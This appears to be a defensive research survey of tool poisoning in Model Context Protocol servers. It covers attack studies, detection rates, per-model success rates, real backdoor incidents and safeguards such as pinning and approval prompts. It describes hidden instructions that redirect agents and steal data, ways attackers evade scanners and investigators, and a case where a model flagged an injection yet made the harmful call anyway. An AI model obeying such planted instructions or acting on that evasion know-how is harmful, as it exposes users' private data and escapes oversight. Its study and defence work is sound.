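A reviewer could try to catch poisoning by rejecting any server whose tool descriptions don't match their code. Shi and colleagues measured how often honest and dishonest servers would fail such a test. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers listed in several directories. For each tool, their program collected the main function, the helper functions it calls (up to three levels deep) and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. A language model then compared the code with the description twice, once prompted to check that they agreed and once prompted to find disagreement. If the two answers differed, a third prompt decided between them.

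The program found a mismatch in 1,907 tools. That is 9.9% of all the tools, or 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a usable description and code to compare. About 35% of the servers had at least one mismatched tool.

The researchers checked 400 results by hand, half flagged and half not, and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. Unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one in the full sample, so the misses affect the estimate more than the false alarms do. If the error rates were the same across the full sample, the program would have missed about 380 tools, and the true share would be nearer 13% than 11%.

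Most of the mismatches look like ordinary carelessness. In the largest group, 35% of cases, the description promises features the code lacks. In about a quarter, the description omits effects such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. One tool offered to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to repeat a message but added a secret key to its reply. In both, the code causes the harm and the description only makes the tool look safe, so these cases fall under the risk of installing untrusted code.

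Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, found a similar share with a different method. They compared the code of 10,240 servers with the servers' documentation files and reported substantial mismatches in about 13%. They counted only functions that the documentation omits, not documented features that the code lacks. One trading server's documentation left out its functions for placing and cancelling orders.

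Mismatches are too common for a reviewer to treat each one as a sign of an attack. Rejecting every server with a mismatched tool would exclude over a third of Shi and colleagues' sample. Checking for mismatches could also miss a poisoned server, since a description can accurately say that a tool adds two numbers and then give instructions about email. Shi and colleagues treat poisoning as a separate problem for this reason. Existing security scanners caught between 5 (the code analyser Semgrep) and 50 (Snyk's Agent Scan) of their 197 confirmed mismatches, but the scanners were looking for other faults, so these figures don't show how well they detect poisoning.

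### Can people recognise a malicious server?

The participants in Song and colleagues' study were mostly students, researchers, developers and security specialists, and 18 of the 20 already had some familiarity with MCP. They used a mock directory of 13 servers with descriptions, source code and installation instructions. Four of the servers were malicious, each using a different attack: tool poisoning, shadowing, a rug pull, or harmful instructions placed in an outside resource that the server reads.

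Participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without any warning. They picked about three each, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious server. Someone who chose three of the 13 at random would do so about 71% of the time, so the participants neither favored the malicious servers nor avoided them. One participant reported paying more attention to what the servers could do.

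The researchers then told participants that four servers were malicious and asked which ones. One participant, a developer with security experience, found all four, and eight found none. Participants found 1.15 on average, compared with 1.2 for naming four servers at random. Some may have named fewer than four, in which case they did a little better than guessing, but the source code and an explicit warning still helped them very little.

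Finally, the researchers revealed which servers were malicious and asked participants how each attack worked. Of the 12 participants who had found at least one malicious server, five could explain the poisoning and the shadowing, and only one could explain the rug pull. Participants with a security background explained an average of 1.7 attacks, compared with 0.8 for the others.

The study shows that people who review servers in the usual way, by looking for file access and network calls, often miss attacks that work through the model. It doesn't show that poisoned text is harder for people to detect than malicious code, because none of the four attacks was plain malware that could serve as a comparison. The sample is small, and the participants knew the directory was a simulation, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own data.

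### Rug pulls and pinning

After a review, a server's author, or someone who has taken it over, can still make it malicious, which is called a rug pull. If the attack is in the code, it usually arrives in a new release of the package, as when an update to the email server postmark-mcp began secretly copying users' mail to an outside address. An attacker can also publish a malicious release of one of the server's dependencies. Song and colleagues report that many users launch servers with npx or uvx, which fetch the package again at each run. Unless the settings name an exact version, the user may get the new code without doing anything.

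On the metadata path, a remote server's operator can edit the tool list without releasing an update, and the host receives the new text the next time it requests the list. A local server can also change its text without an update, as the fact-of-the-day server did at its second launch. But its package must then contain either the second description or the code that fetches it, and a careful reviewer could find either one beforehand.

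The operator of a remote server can also poison the tool list for one person. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows tool lists to vary by user. The July 2026 revision ended lists that vary by connection (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but a server that requires sign-in can still identify the account making each request. A security researcher who inspects the server from another account would see only the clean list. Local code can also target one person, for example by checking the name of the user's account, but that check remains in a file on the victim's disk.

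Pinning is the usual defence against later changes. A user can pin a version, so that her computer keeps running release 1.2 when 1.3 appears, or pin a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents. The hash is stricter because it changes if the file is altered, whereas an attacker may be able to put different files under the same version label. Invariant Labs recommended hashing tool descriptions as well as packages. The table shows what each kind of pin does, assuming that the host refuses anything that fails the check.

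| What changes after approval | Pinned package version | Pinned package hash | Pinned hash of tool metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release with malicious code | Blocks it | Blocks it | No help if the descriptions stay the same |
| New release with poisoned descriptions | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Malicious release of a dependency | Blocks it only if she pins dependencies too | Blocks it only if she pins dependencies too | No help if the descriptions stay the same |
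| Local server fetches new descriptions from the web | No help | No help | Blocks it |
| Remote server gets new code | No package to pin | No package to pin | No help if the descriptions stay the same |
| Remote server gets new descriptions | No package to pin | No package to pin | Blocks it |

A metadata hash also works when the operator targets one user, because her host compares the text it has just received with the text she approved. The hash needs to cover the main description and the parameter names and descriptions, since any of them can contain instructions. Pinning doesn't help if the server was malicious from the start, because it preserves the poisoned version.

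*ChainWatch* (2026) notes that clients have no built-in mechanism to detect a changed tool definition, so each host has to add its own, as ChatGPT does for company workspaces.

Hosts that add a check will also raise false alarms. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry over 89 days and found that 11.9% of their entries changed within 30 days. If tool lists change at the same rate, a user with ten servers would get roughly one alert a month, nearly always for a harmless change. That seems bearable, but the tool lists that servers send to hosts may change more or less often than their registry entries. In Song and colleagues' study, nine participants said they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses.

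The same registry data suggest that a central auditor can't replace the user-side check. An auditor who rechecked only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. The share falls to about 10% when newly listed servers are included.

### What an investigator finds afterwards

Suppose the user discovers that someone has her private key. If the calculator's own code took it, security software may have recorded the calculator's process opening the key file and contacting an outside address, and network logs may also show the connection. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to tool poisoning, gives the example of a document summariser that unexpectedly makes web requests. The malicious package is probably still on her disk, where an investigator can examine it. But code with her full permissions could delete some of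 this evidence, including the host's own records.

If a poisoned tool description leads an agent to send a user's key to a remote server, the logs record her usual agent opening a file and calling a tool she had approved. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar example based on techniques its investigators have seen used against companies' agents. A finance team's agent is connected to a supplier database, an email account and an outside service that checks invoices. An update to the outside service keeps the tool's name and summary but adds hidden instructions to its description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its request to the service. The analyst gets a sensible answer, and with default settings there may be no alert because the agent had permission for every step.

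Shadowing leaves even less to go on, because the log may not mention the malicious server at all.

Tool calls prompted by a poisoned description can leave better evidence than malware does. If the host logs the calls' arguments, the log contains the stolen text or the attacker's address, unless the description also led the model to encode it. A redirected email may still be in the user's sent folder. Malware can encrypt what it steals before sending it, so an investigator may never learn what was taken. But according to *ChainWatch*, the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to log tool calls, so the arguments may be lost when the session ends.

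Microsoft advises companies to combine records from tool servers with records of the agent's behaviour, and to look for new outside addresses, longer arguments and unusual queries. This could reveal the theft of the invoices, but not necessarily its cause. The operator of a remote server can restore the clean description as soon as the agent has acted, so an investigator who requests the tool list the next day will find nothing wrong. Without a saved copy of the list that the model read, a redirected email could look like a mistake by the model.

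## How often poisoning works and how often attackers use it

A poisoned description may be hard to trace afterwards, but it works only if the model follows it and, where the host asks for approval, the user agrees. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly measured how often models follow poisoned descriptions, and the results have changed a good deal. They know much less about how often users approve, or about what attackers do in practice.

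### Code and text in the same test

Zhao and colleagues measured an average success rate of 89.3% for poisoned metadata, against 100% for malicious code. Fifteen of the sixteen metadata failures came from one of the ten pairings of host and model, GPT-4o in Cursor. On the other nine pairings, poisoned metadata was almost as reliable as code, working every time on eight and in 14 of 15 trials on the ninth.

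Malicious code in a tool function also depends on the model, because it runs only when the model calls the tool, which happened every time in these trials. Start-up code runs without a tool call. Each figure comes from a single example server, so 89.3% is the success rate of one poisoned description and may not hold for others.

Hidden instructions in prompt templates, the route Croce and South used to get a bank balance, worked less often, in 46.7% of trials. The success rate depended heavily on how the host packaged the template. Claude Desktop passes it to the model as a text file, and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the hidden instructions there in 93.3% of trials. The host fast-agent pastes the template into the user's message, and the same model never followed the hidden instructions there.

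The team also generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and ran two scanners on them. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan caught only four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which has a language model read the server's source code and configuration, did better:

| What was malicious | Servers AI-Infra-Guard caught, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Start-up code | 10 |
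| Tool functions | 7 |
| Tool descriptions | 4 |

These samples are small, but they suggest that an attacker who expects this scanner has a better chance of hiding an attack in a description than in code. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. mcp-scan has to launch a local server to read its tools, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan is finished.

### How the models of 2025 responded

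Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested many more descriptions in *MCPTox*. They used the tool lists of 45 live servers, which had 353 tools in all. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded the tool call it produced. An attack succeeded if the model called one of the server's legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. The poisoned tool never had to run, so these attacks were close to shadowing. The abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but the paper's breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497.

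The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. It ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused outright most often, but in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text and done what the user asked.

More capable models were often easier to mislead. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8b raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. The researchers attribute this to better instruction-following, which also makes a model more likely to follow the attacker's instructions.

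Success also varied by type of attack. Descriptions that altered a parameter in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for descriptions that made the model call a different tool from the one it was about to use. The higher rate for altered parameters is a problem for approval prompts, because a user who has just asked for an email expects to see an email call and may not check the address.

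An attacker also has to write the text for the place where the model will read it. Wang and colleagues took instructions from InjecAgent, an older test that hides them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The moved instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8b with reasoning on and never with it off. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp experiments, text written for a tool description failed when it arrived in a message. Because both teams moved text out of the setting it was written for, neither result shows that models are generally more likely to follow instructions from one channel than the other.

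These rates measure only whether the model produced the harmful call. The researchers did not run the calls, and no user had to approve them.

### Descriptions that a program improves

A real attacker can keep revising a tool description until it works, whereas a benchmark's attacks are fixed. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this revision over up to three rounds. One language model proposed descriptions, a second judged whether they looked malicious, and a third showed whether an agent would follow them. The paper then tested the resulting descriptions on 12 model settings, using the 548 MCPTox cases in which the attack requires the agent to call a different tool from the one the user needs.

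The revised descriptions succeeded more often than the handwritten ones in all 12 settings, by more than ten percentage points in eight. On o1-mini, the success rate rose from 59.5% to 82.9%. The highest rate, 84.2%, was on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but I would not rely on that figure.

The handwritten descriptions scored 48.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo in this study, but only about 3% on the same kind of case in MCPTox. The two studies share authors and agree fairly well on most other models, so their setups for GPT-3.5 Turbo probably differed.

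The revised descriptions were also harder to detect. With o1-mini as the judge, AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the handwritten descriptions and 1.0% of the revised ones. A stronger detector flagged 77.4% of the handwritten descriptions and 31.4% of the revised ones, and an attacker would have no easy way of knowing which ones it would catch.

The models in this study came from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini families, and all are now old.

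### The same attacks in seven hosts

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested four poisoned tools on each of seven hosts. One tool was designed to read sensitive files, one to log the user's activity, one to create a phishing link and one to run a remote script. Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, seven were partly safe and five were unsafe. Four of the unsafe results were in Cursor, and the fifth was in the coding agent Cline, which ran a remote script.

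Huang and colleagues conclude that attack success rates ranged from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in Cursor, but their results table marks Claude Desktop as partly safe against the logging tool. With only four tests per host, the percentages are also less precise than they look.

The comparison doesn't isolate the host's effect, either. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor chose among several models by default, Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow ran Claude Opus 4. The researchers attribute several of the safe results to the model's refusal. For example, Claude Desktop declined to read the files even though it had permission. Some of Cursor's poor results may therefore come from the models it chose.

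### Results on models from 2026

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) is the most recent and largest of these experiments. It ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 set-ups in July 2026. Eleven set-ups used frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, and one used OpenAI's programming interface directly. Each agent had a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned text. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder and set up a listening server to act as the attacker's server.

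Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that gave a valid result. Most of the 45 attacks put their instructions in a tool's description, and the rest used other routes, such as tool results. The differences between models were enormous:

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
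| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The newer Claude models resisted poisoning far better than the older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. This study could not include the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since July.

The frameworks made less difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the researchers found no deliberate check for poisoned descriptions in any framework's code. The two frameworks with the lowest rates resisted attacks by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the attacks that reused a legitimate tool's name, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required.

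A "success" in this study covers several outcomes. In 255 runs, 2.8% of the valid total, the planted secret reached the listening server. In another 487, the agent contacted the listening server without sending the secret. Most of the rest were calls to a tool on the malicious server itself, which only recorded the call. If the malicious server were remote, the call would have gone directly to the attacker, although a call that merely named the attacker's address need not have included the secret. The real rate of theft is therefore between 2.8% and 22.9%, depending on where the malicious server ran.

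A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is careful. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Those tests did not measure how often each model completed the task without an attack, so a model that handled tools badly in them would also look resistant. There is clearer evidence of caution for Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description when it did.

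In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

The attacks came from published techniques, and the newest models may have been trained on similar ones, so the attacks' 0.4% success rate could understate the danger from an attacker who writes new ones for a particular model. Li and colleagues' method of revising descriptions would be a harder test, but they did not try it on any Claude model.

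### An illustrative estimate

The chance that a poisoned description works is roughly the chance that the model complies multiplied by the chance that the harmful call gets past any approval step. Suppose 1,000 people connect the same malicious server. The table uses Shaikh and Montaruli's results for the first chance. For the second, it uses a guess that users approve half of the harmful calls they see, because none of these experiments measured the approval rate.

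| Route | Victims with no approval step | Victims if one call needs approval | Victims if two calls need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Text, Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Text, GPT-5.5 | 124 | 62 | 31 |
| Text, Amazon Nova Pro | 497 | 248 | 124 |
| Start-up code that can reach the target | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first column matters because most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied have no approval step. One of them, NextChat, logs the model's request and passes it to the tool without asking the user. Even when a host does ask, the user will probably approve a redirected email, because it involves a single call that she requested. Stealing a file may take two calls she didn't expect, one to read the file and one to send it, so the last column is a better guide for that attack.

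An attacker would also choose the description that works best, while the table averages 45 attacks. The most effective group of attacks in the study, which put instructions in a language other than English, succeeded in 66.0% of runs, excluding AG2. Against Claude Fable 5, an attacker would have had few options, because only two attacks of any kind succeeded.

Repeated conversations would not help the attacker much, because whether an attack works seems to depend mostly on the particular text, model and framework. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the entire experiment, 93.5% of the combinations had the same result as before. A user whose agent ignores a description once will therefore probably be safe from it in later conversations. If each conversation were independent, a 1.5% chance of success would grow to about 36% over 30 conversations.

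### When an attacker would still choose text

Based on the table, an attacker whose code runs on an unrestricted local server has no reason to use poisoned text for anything that code can reach. The text is less likely to work, and it can expose the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 28 times for every successful attack, and a user who sees a refusal that mentions a tool's description knows where to look.

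Attackers have more reason to use poisoning when their code can't reach the target. The remote weather service with no linked accounts has no other way into the user's mailbox, so poisoning is worth trying even with a 1.5% chance of success. If 100,000 people who used Claude Opus 4.8 connected such a service, and nothing else stopped the attack, about 1,500 of them would be victims. Targeting each additional user takes almost no extra money or effort, so the attacker can tolerate a low success rate.

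Code review or scanning can also make a poisoned description a better choice for an attacker than malicious code. This happens when the chance that the description passes the check, multiplied by the chance that it then works, is higher than the chance that the code passes. In Zhao and colleagues' test, AI-Infra-Guard missed six of ten poisoned descriptions and three of ten malicious tool functions. Against that scanner, a poisoned description would be the better choice only if it worked more than half the time after passing.

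The description in Zhao and colleagues' own experiment reached 89.3% on mid-2025 models, well above the break-even point. None of the 18 models in the July 2026 study averaged above 50%, though Amazon Nova Pro came very close. By this rough estimate, an attacker facing AI-Infra-Guard would have preferred a poisoned description in 2025 and would now usually prefer a malicious tool function. The samples of ten are too small to fix the break-even point precisely, and it would be lower for a description that a program had revised to avoid detection.

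### The postmark-mcp backdoor

The best-known attack by a malicious tool server used code. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send mail through the email service Postmark, was copying its users' messages to an outside address.

The package was an impersonation. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, and Koi Security found that the developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository and published it on npm under the same name. The first fifteen versions behaved properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the outside address in the blind-copy field of every email. Koi Security put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week.

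The postmark-mcp backdoor had almost the same goal as Invariant Labs' email experiment, but it worked better. Invariant's redirected emails never reached their real recipients, whereas the backdoor let every message arrive as normal and sent a copy to the attacker. It also didn't need the model to cooperate. Because the stolen mail left through Postmark's own service, a sandbox that allowed the server to contact only Postmark would not have stopped it.

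The attacker did not need poisoning because users had already given the package permission to send their mail, which a malicious calculator would not have had.

Microsoft's example of the poisoned invoice service, described earlier, is the closest counterpart on the metadata path, but it is an illustration, not a documented theft.

### How many servers carry poisoned descriptions

Several teams have looked for poisoning in public servers, with very different results. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues that reported general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers and MCP-specific weaknesses, including tool poisoning, in 5.5%. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and found no overt poisoning.

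False alarms could account for much of the gap. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings in other categories by hand, and only 56% were real. For command injection, where outside text ends up in a system command, the share was 17%, so the uncorrected results overstated that weakness about sixfold.

Descriptions are also easy to misjudge. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions and ran it on 125 harmless ones from ten public servers. It flagged nine (7.2%), mostly because they named another tool, as helpful descriptions often do. If false alarms fell at random at that rate, about half of harmless servers with ten tools would have at least one. A survey that reports suspicious descriptions in 5.5% of servers may therefore have found very few attacks, or none.

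Kraishan found no poisoning and gives an upper limit of 0.03% of servers, or about six in the whole registry. He calculated that limit as if all 14,353 servers had been checked for poisoning, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it read. The same calculation on those 4,238 repositories gives a limit of about 0.09%, or some 20 servers if the rest of the registry is similar. His patterns would also miss disguised instructions, and he could not check how well they detect poisoning because they found none.

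The official registry lists only some of the available servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* collected 67,057 server entries from several directories in mid-2025, about three times as many as the official registry held a year later, although the same server can appear in more than one directory.

None of this shows that attackers prefer code. Kraishan's eight categories cover careless faults such as missing passwords, and none would catch a deliberate backdoor like the one in postmark-mcp. Lists of known vulnerabilities have a similar gap. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 public records and confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities, mostly command injection, access to files outside the permitted folder and remote code execution. These are accidental flaws in legitimate software, whereas poisoned descriptions are deliberate, so their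 absence from such a list is weak evidence of how often attackers use them.

In the registry, 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. An attacker could exploit this kind of change. Kraishan thinks most were routine moves, but nothing in the registry or a user's host distinguishes a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no history of tool definitions, so nobody can check whether a description changed.

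Even a perfect scan of a remote server's source code would not show which descriptions the operator sends to users. Surveys of source code are therefore least likely to find poisoned descriptions on remote servers, where such descriptions are most useful to attackers.

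## Choosing safeguards for each kind of attack

People who doubt that tool poisoning matters usually advise users to connect only to servers they trust, and many people who take poisoning seriously give the same advice. It is sound because an honest author neither steals through the code nor hides instructions in a tool's description. But it doesn't help when someone takes over a trusted server, or when the user trusts a server for only one purpose.

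### Where trust in a publisher runs out

In July 2026 attackers published malicious versions of npm packages from AsyncAPI, an established open-source project. Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) reports that developers received them through normal updates. The attackers published a stable release 24 minutes after a test release, with the same payload. Blocking install scripts didn't stop the payload, because it ran when a program loaded the package. The malware also had modules for stealing credentials and poisoning AI tools, but the attackers had disabled them in this build.

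A developer who had vetted AsyncAPI would have been right to trust it until that day. Someone who takes over a tool server's package in the same way can change both the server's code and its tool descriptions.

A user may trust a weather service to supply forecasts without trusting it with her mail, but MCP gives her no way to record that. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed extension to the protocol, explains that a certificate shows that the host reached the address it asked for, and the sign-in shows that the user may use the server, but neither specifies which data the server may receive. Once the host admits a server, it also admits every tool the server lists, including any added later.

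MCP's own rule on descriptions has the same limit, because it treats trust as a yes-or-no question about the whole server. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, quotes the specification's advice to consider descriptions of tool behaviour untrusted "unless obtained from a trusted server".

### Five safeguards

The table compares five safeguards. A session here means one conversation, with the tools and text that the host loads into it.

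| Safeguard | Code path | Metadata path | What it leaves | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the publisher | Stops servers that are malicious from the start | Same | Later takeovers, and trusted servers that exceed their purpose | Rules out many small community servers |
| Limit the server's permissions | Stops most theft of files and credentials | Little effect | Everything the agent can do with other tools | Set-up work, and some servers need broad access |
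| Keep servers in separate sessions | No effect on an unrestricted local server | Stops one server's text from misusing another server's tools | The host's built-in tools, and anything private in the session | No tasks that combine the servers |
| Limit which tools may receive data from which others | Withholds data the agent would have sent to the server | Stops private data from reaching the server as an argument | Harm within a permitted flow, such as an email to the wrong person | Someone must write the rules, and they block some honest requests |
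| Require approval for outgoing actions | No effect on connections the server makes itself | Stops the calls that the user recognises as wrong | Calls that look routine | Interruptions |

An unrestricted local server can undo most of these safeguards, because its code can edit the host's settings for every session and remove the approval step. The user should therefore limit the server's permissions before relying on the last three. Those three matter most with a remote server, because the operator's code can already reach only the operator's machine and any accounts the user has linked.

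### Private data, untrusted instructions and an exit

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users to avoid combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. If any one is missing, data theft fails even when the model follows every instruction it reads.

A single server can supply all three. GitHub's official server could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed changes) that outsiders can see. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, so no vendor sees the full set or can fix the problem for them.

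He doubts that detectors can replace removing an element. He calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

A poisoned remote server supplies both the instructions and a way to send data out, so the user can separate them from private data only by keeping that data out of the session or disconnecting the server. With a local server that has no network access, she can also turn off every other tool that can send data.

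The easiest safeguard for a vendor is usually to block the routes by which stolen data could leave. On his weblog page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison praises ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules, so an attacker can't get around them by manipulating the model. Hidden instructions can still distort an answer. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode reduces functionality and suits people at higher risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

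It is also hard to block every route an agent could use to send data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own. The security firm Prompt Armor got the agent to upload files there with the attacker's credentials, so the files landed in the attacker's account. Google's coding tool Antigravity also had a list, which by default included webhook.site, the service Croce and South used to collect a bank balance.

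Willison's combination covers only data theft. An agent that can delete files or send payments can do harm without any private data leaving, so blocking the agent from sending data out would not prevent that harm.

### Separating servers and controlling what passes between them

Using separate sessions helps because if the host loads the weather service without the email server, the model has no email tool to carry out an instruction to redirect mail. The user can separate sessions this way by turning servers off before starting, or by keeping a second profile with its own list of servers. Hosts already keep a separate connection to each server, but as Trail of Bits argued, this doesn't help once the model reads all the descriptions together.

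The session must also be free of other private data, which can be hard to ensure because Claude's ordinary chat can draw on saved memories of earlier conversations. Willison describes how a researcher, Ayush Paul, exploited this with a web page that posed as a sign-in system and had Claude spell out the user's name by following links letter by letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer without any connected mailbox. Anthropic has since closed that route.

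Separation also removes much of the reason to use MCP. A user who wants to know whether it will rain on the day of her flight needs her calendar and the forecast in one conversation. In the Hacker News thread *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, the commenter TeMPOraL pointed out that the web deliberately stops users from combining services that don't trust each other. Vendors negotiate each integration instead. TeMPOraL thought the same policy would make MCP nearly useless, or let a few large companies decide what people may connect.

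Controlling the flow of data is less drastic, because both servers stay in the session. The host might allow the forecast into an email but keep anything from the mailbox out of calls to the weather tool. This is hard to enforce exactly, because a model can paraphrase what it has read, and the paraphrase carries no label showing its source. A cruder rule that is easier to enforce is to block the weather tool for the rest of the session once the agent has opened the mailbox. The user can still ask for the forecast first and then write the email.

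MCP doesn't yet support such rules. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* would let a host check, before sending data to a server, that the server's clearance is at least as high as the data's sensitivity. The idea comes from military computing. MCP's *Security Charter*, dated June 2026, lists the proposal as a draft.

For now, protecting against shadowing falls to host developers. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the part of an MCP system that could stop them earliest. It describes the host as the last place where a program can check a model's decision before a tool runs. It also maps existing defences onto the same scheme and finds that most of the protection centres on individual tools, with persistent gaps at the host, the network and the supply chain. Rules about data flow are the safeguard best suited to shadowing, but they belong in the host and so are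 among the least available.

Invariant Labs' email experiment sent the stolen mail through the email tool, which was allowed to have it, so rules about data flow would not have stopped the attack. A suitable safeguard is a list of permitted recipients or a person who checks the address.

### How much an approval prompt catches

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people notice a harmful call. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

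The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But a dangerous command is easier to spot than a wrong address in an email the user has just requested. *MCP-38* gives the example of a description that adds a blind-copy address to another server's email tool while leaving the real recipient in place. If users behave like the testers, one approval step stops about one harmful call in seven, compared with the half assumed in the earlier estimate.

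Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, but the gap suggests that people read more closely when a question is rare and substantial. A host that asks only before sending an email, making a payment or publishing something would probably get better answers than one that asks before opening every file.

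Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in this mode. Those attacks were not tool poisoning, and Anthropic's screening for hidden instructions covers web pages, files and tool outputs. The check on each action should still catch some calls triggered by a poisoned tool description, but *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported within weeks that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past it.

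The Coalition for Secure AI adds that organisations can lock the host's settings so that staff can't turn confirmation off. They can also have a server itself ask the user to confirm an action, although a malicious server would not ask. If the trusted email server asks before it sends, the user gets a chance to stop a poisoned calculator even in a host with no approval step.

### The NSA's advice

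The NSA's May 2026 paper addresses organisations that use MCP for sensitive work. It describes weaknesses, including that a server can often change its capabilities or data access after approval without anyone asking the user again. Most of its recommendations apply familiar security practice to a new kind of program.

Several safeguards limit attacks through a server's code. Organisations should prefer actively maintained projects, since many popular servers no longer are, and put new servers through their strictest code audit. They should run servers locally where possible, list approved ones in an internal registry, and deny each server access to files and networks it doesn't need. They should also keep an inventory of servers, patch known flaws and scan their own networks for unapproved servers.

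The NSA's most useful recommendation against attacks through tool metadata is to match tools to classes of data. The organisation groups tools for public data, such as weather, and controls access to tools for health or financial records separately. An agent misled by a poisoned weather tool description then has no access to health records, provided the two groups never share a session. The NSA also recommends blocking the agent from forwarding parameters when it is unclear where the data came from, and suggests a proxy that allows only specific outside addresses or software that looks for sensitive data in outgoing traffic.

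The NSA's advice on parameters includes a case similar to the calculator, in which an attacker uses the "context" parameter of a mathematical tool to trigger file operations while the arithmetic stays valid. The NSA therefore recommends checking each call against a defined schema, with limits on size and range. These checks would stop an agent from putting a whole conversation into a field meant for a number, but they would do less for a free-text field.

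The NSA recommends running servers locally, which keeps private data away from an outside provider but also runs the server author's code on the organisation's machines. This is worthwhile only with the confinement that the NSA recommends alongside it. It also recommends signing messages, which shows that nobody altered them on the way but does not stop a malicious author from signing a poisoned description.

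Microsoft advises companies to review a changed tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's standing instructions, because the model reads both. Its software for detecting prompt attacks can also scan descriptions for commands that don't belong in documentation.

### A developer adds a community server

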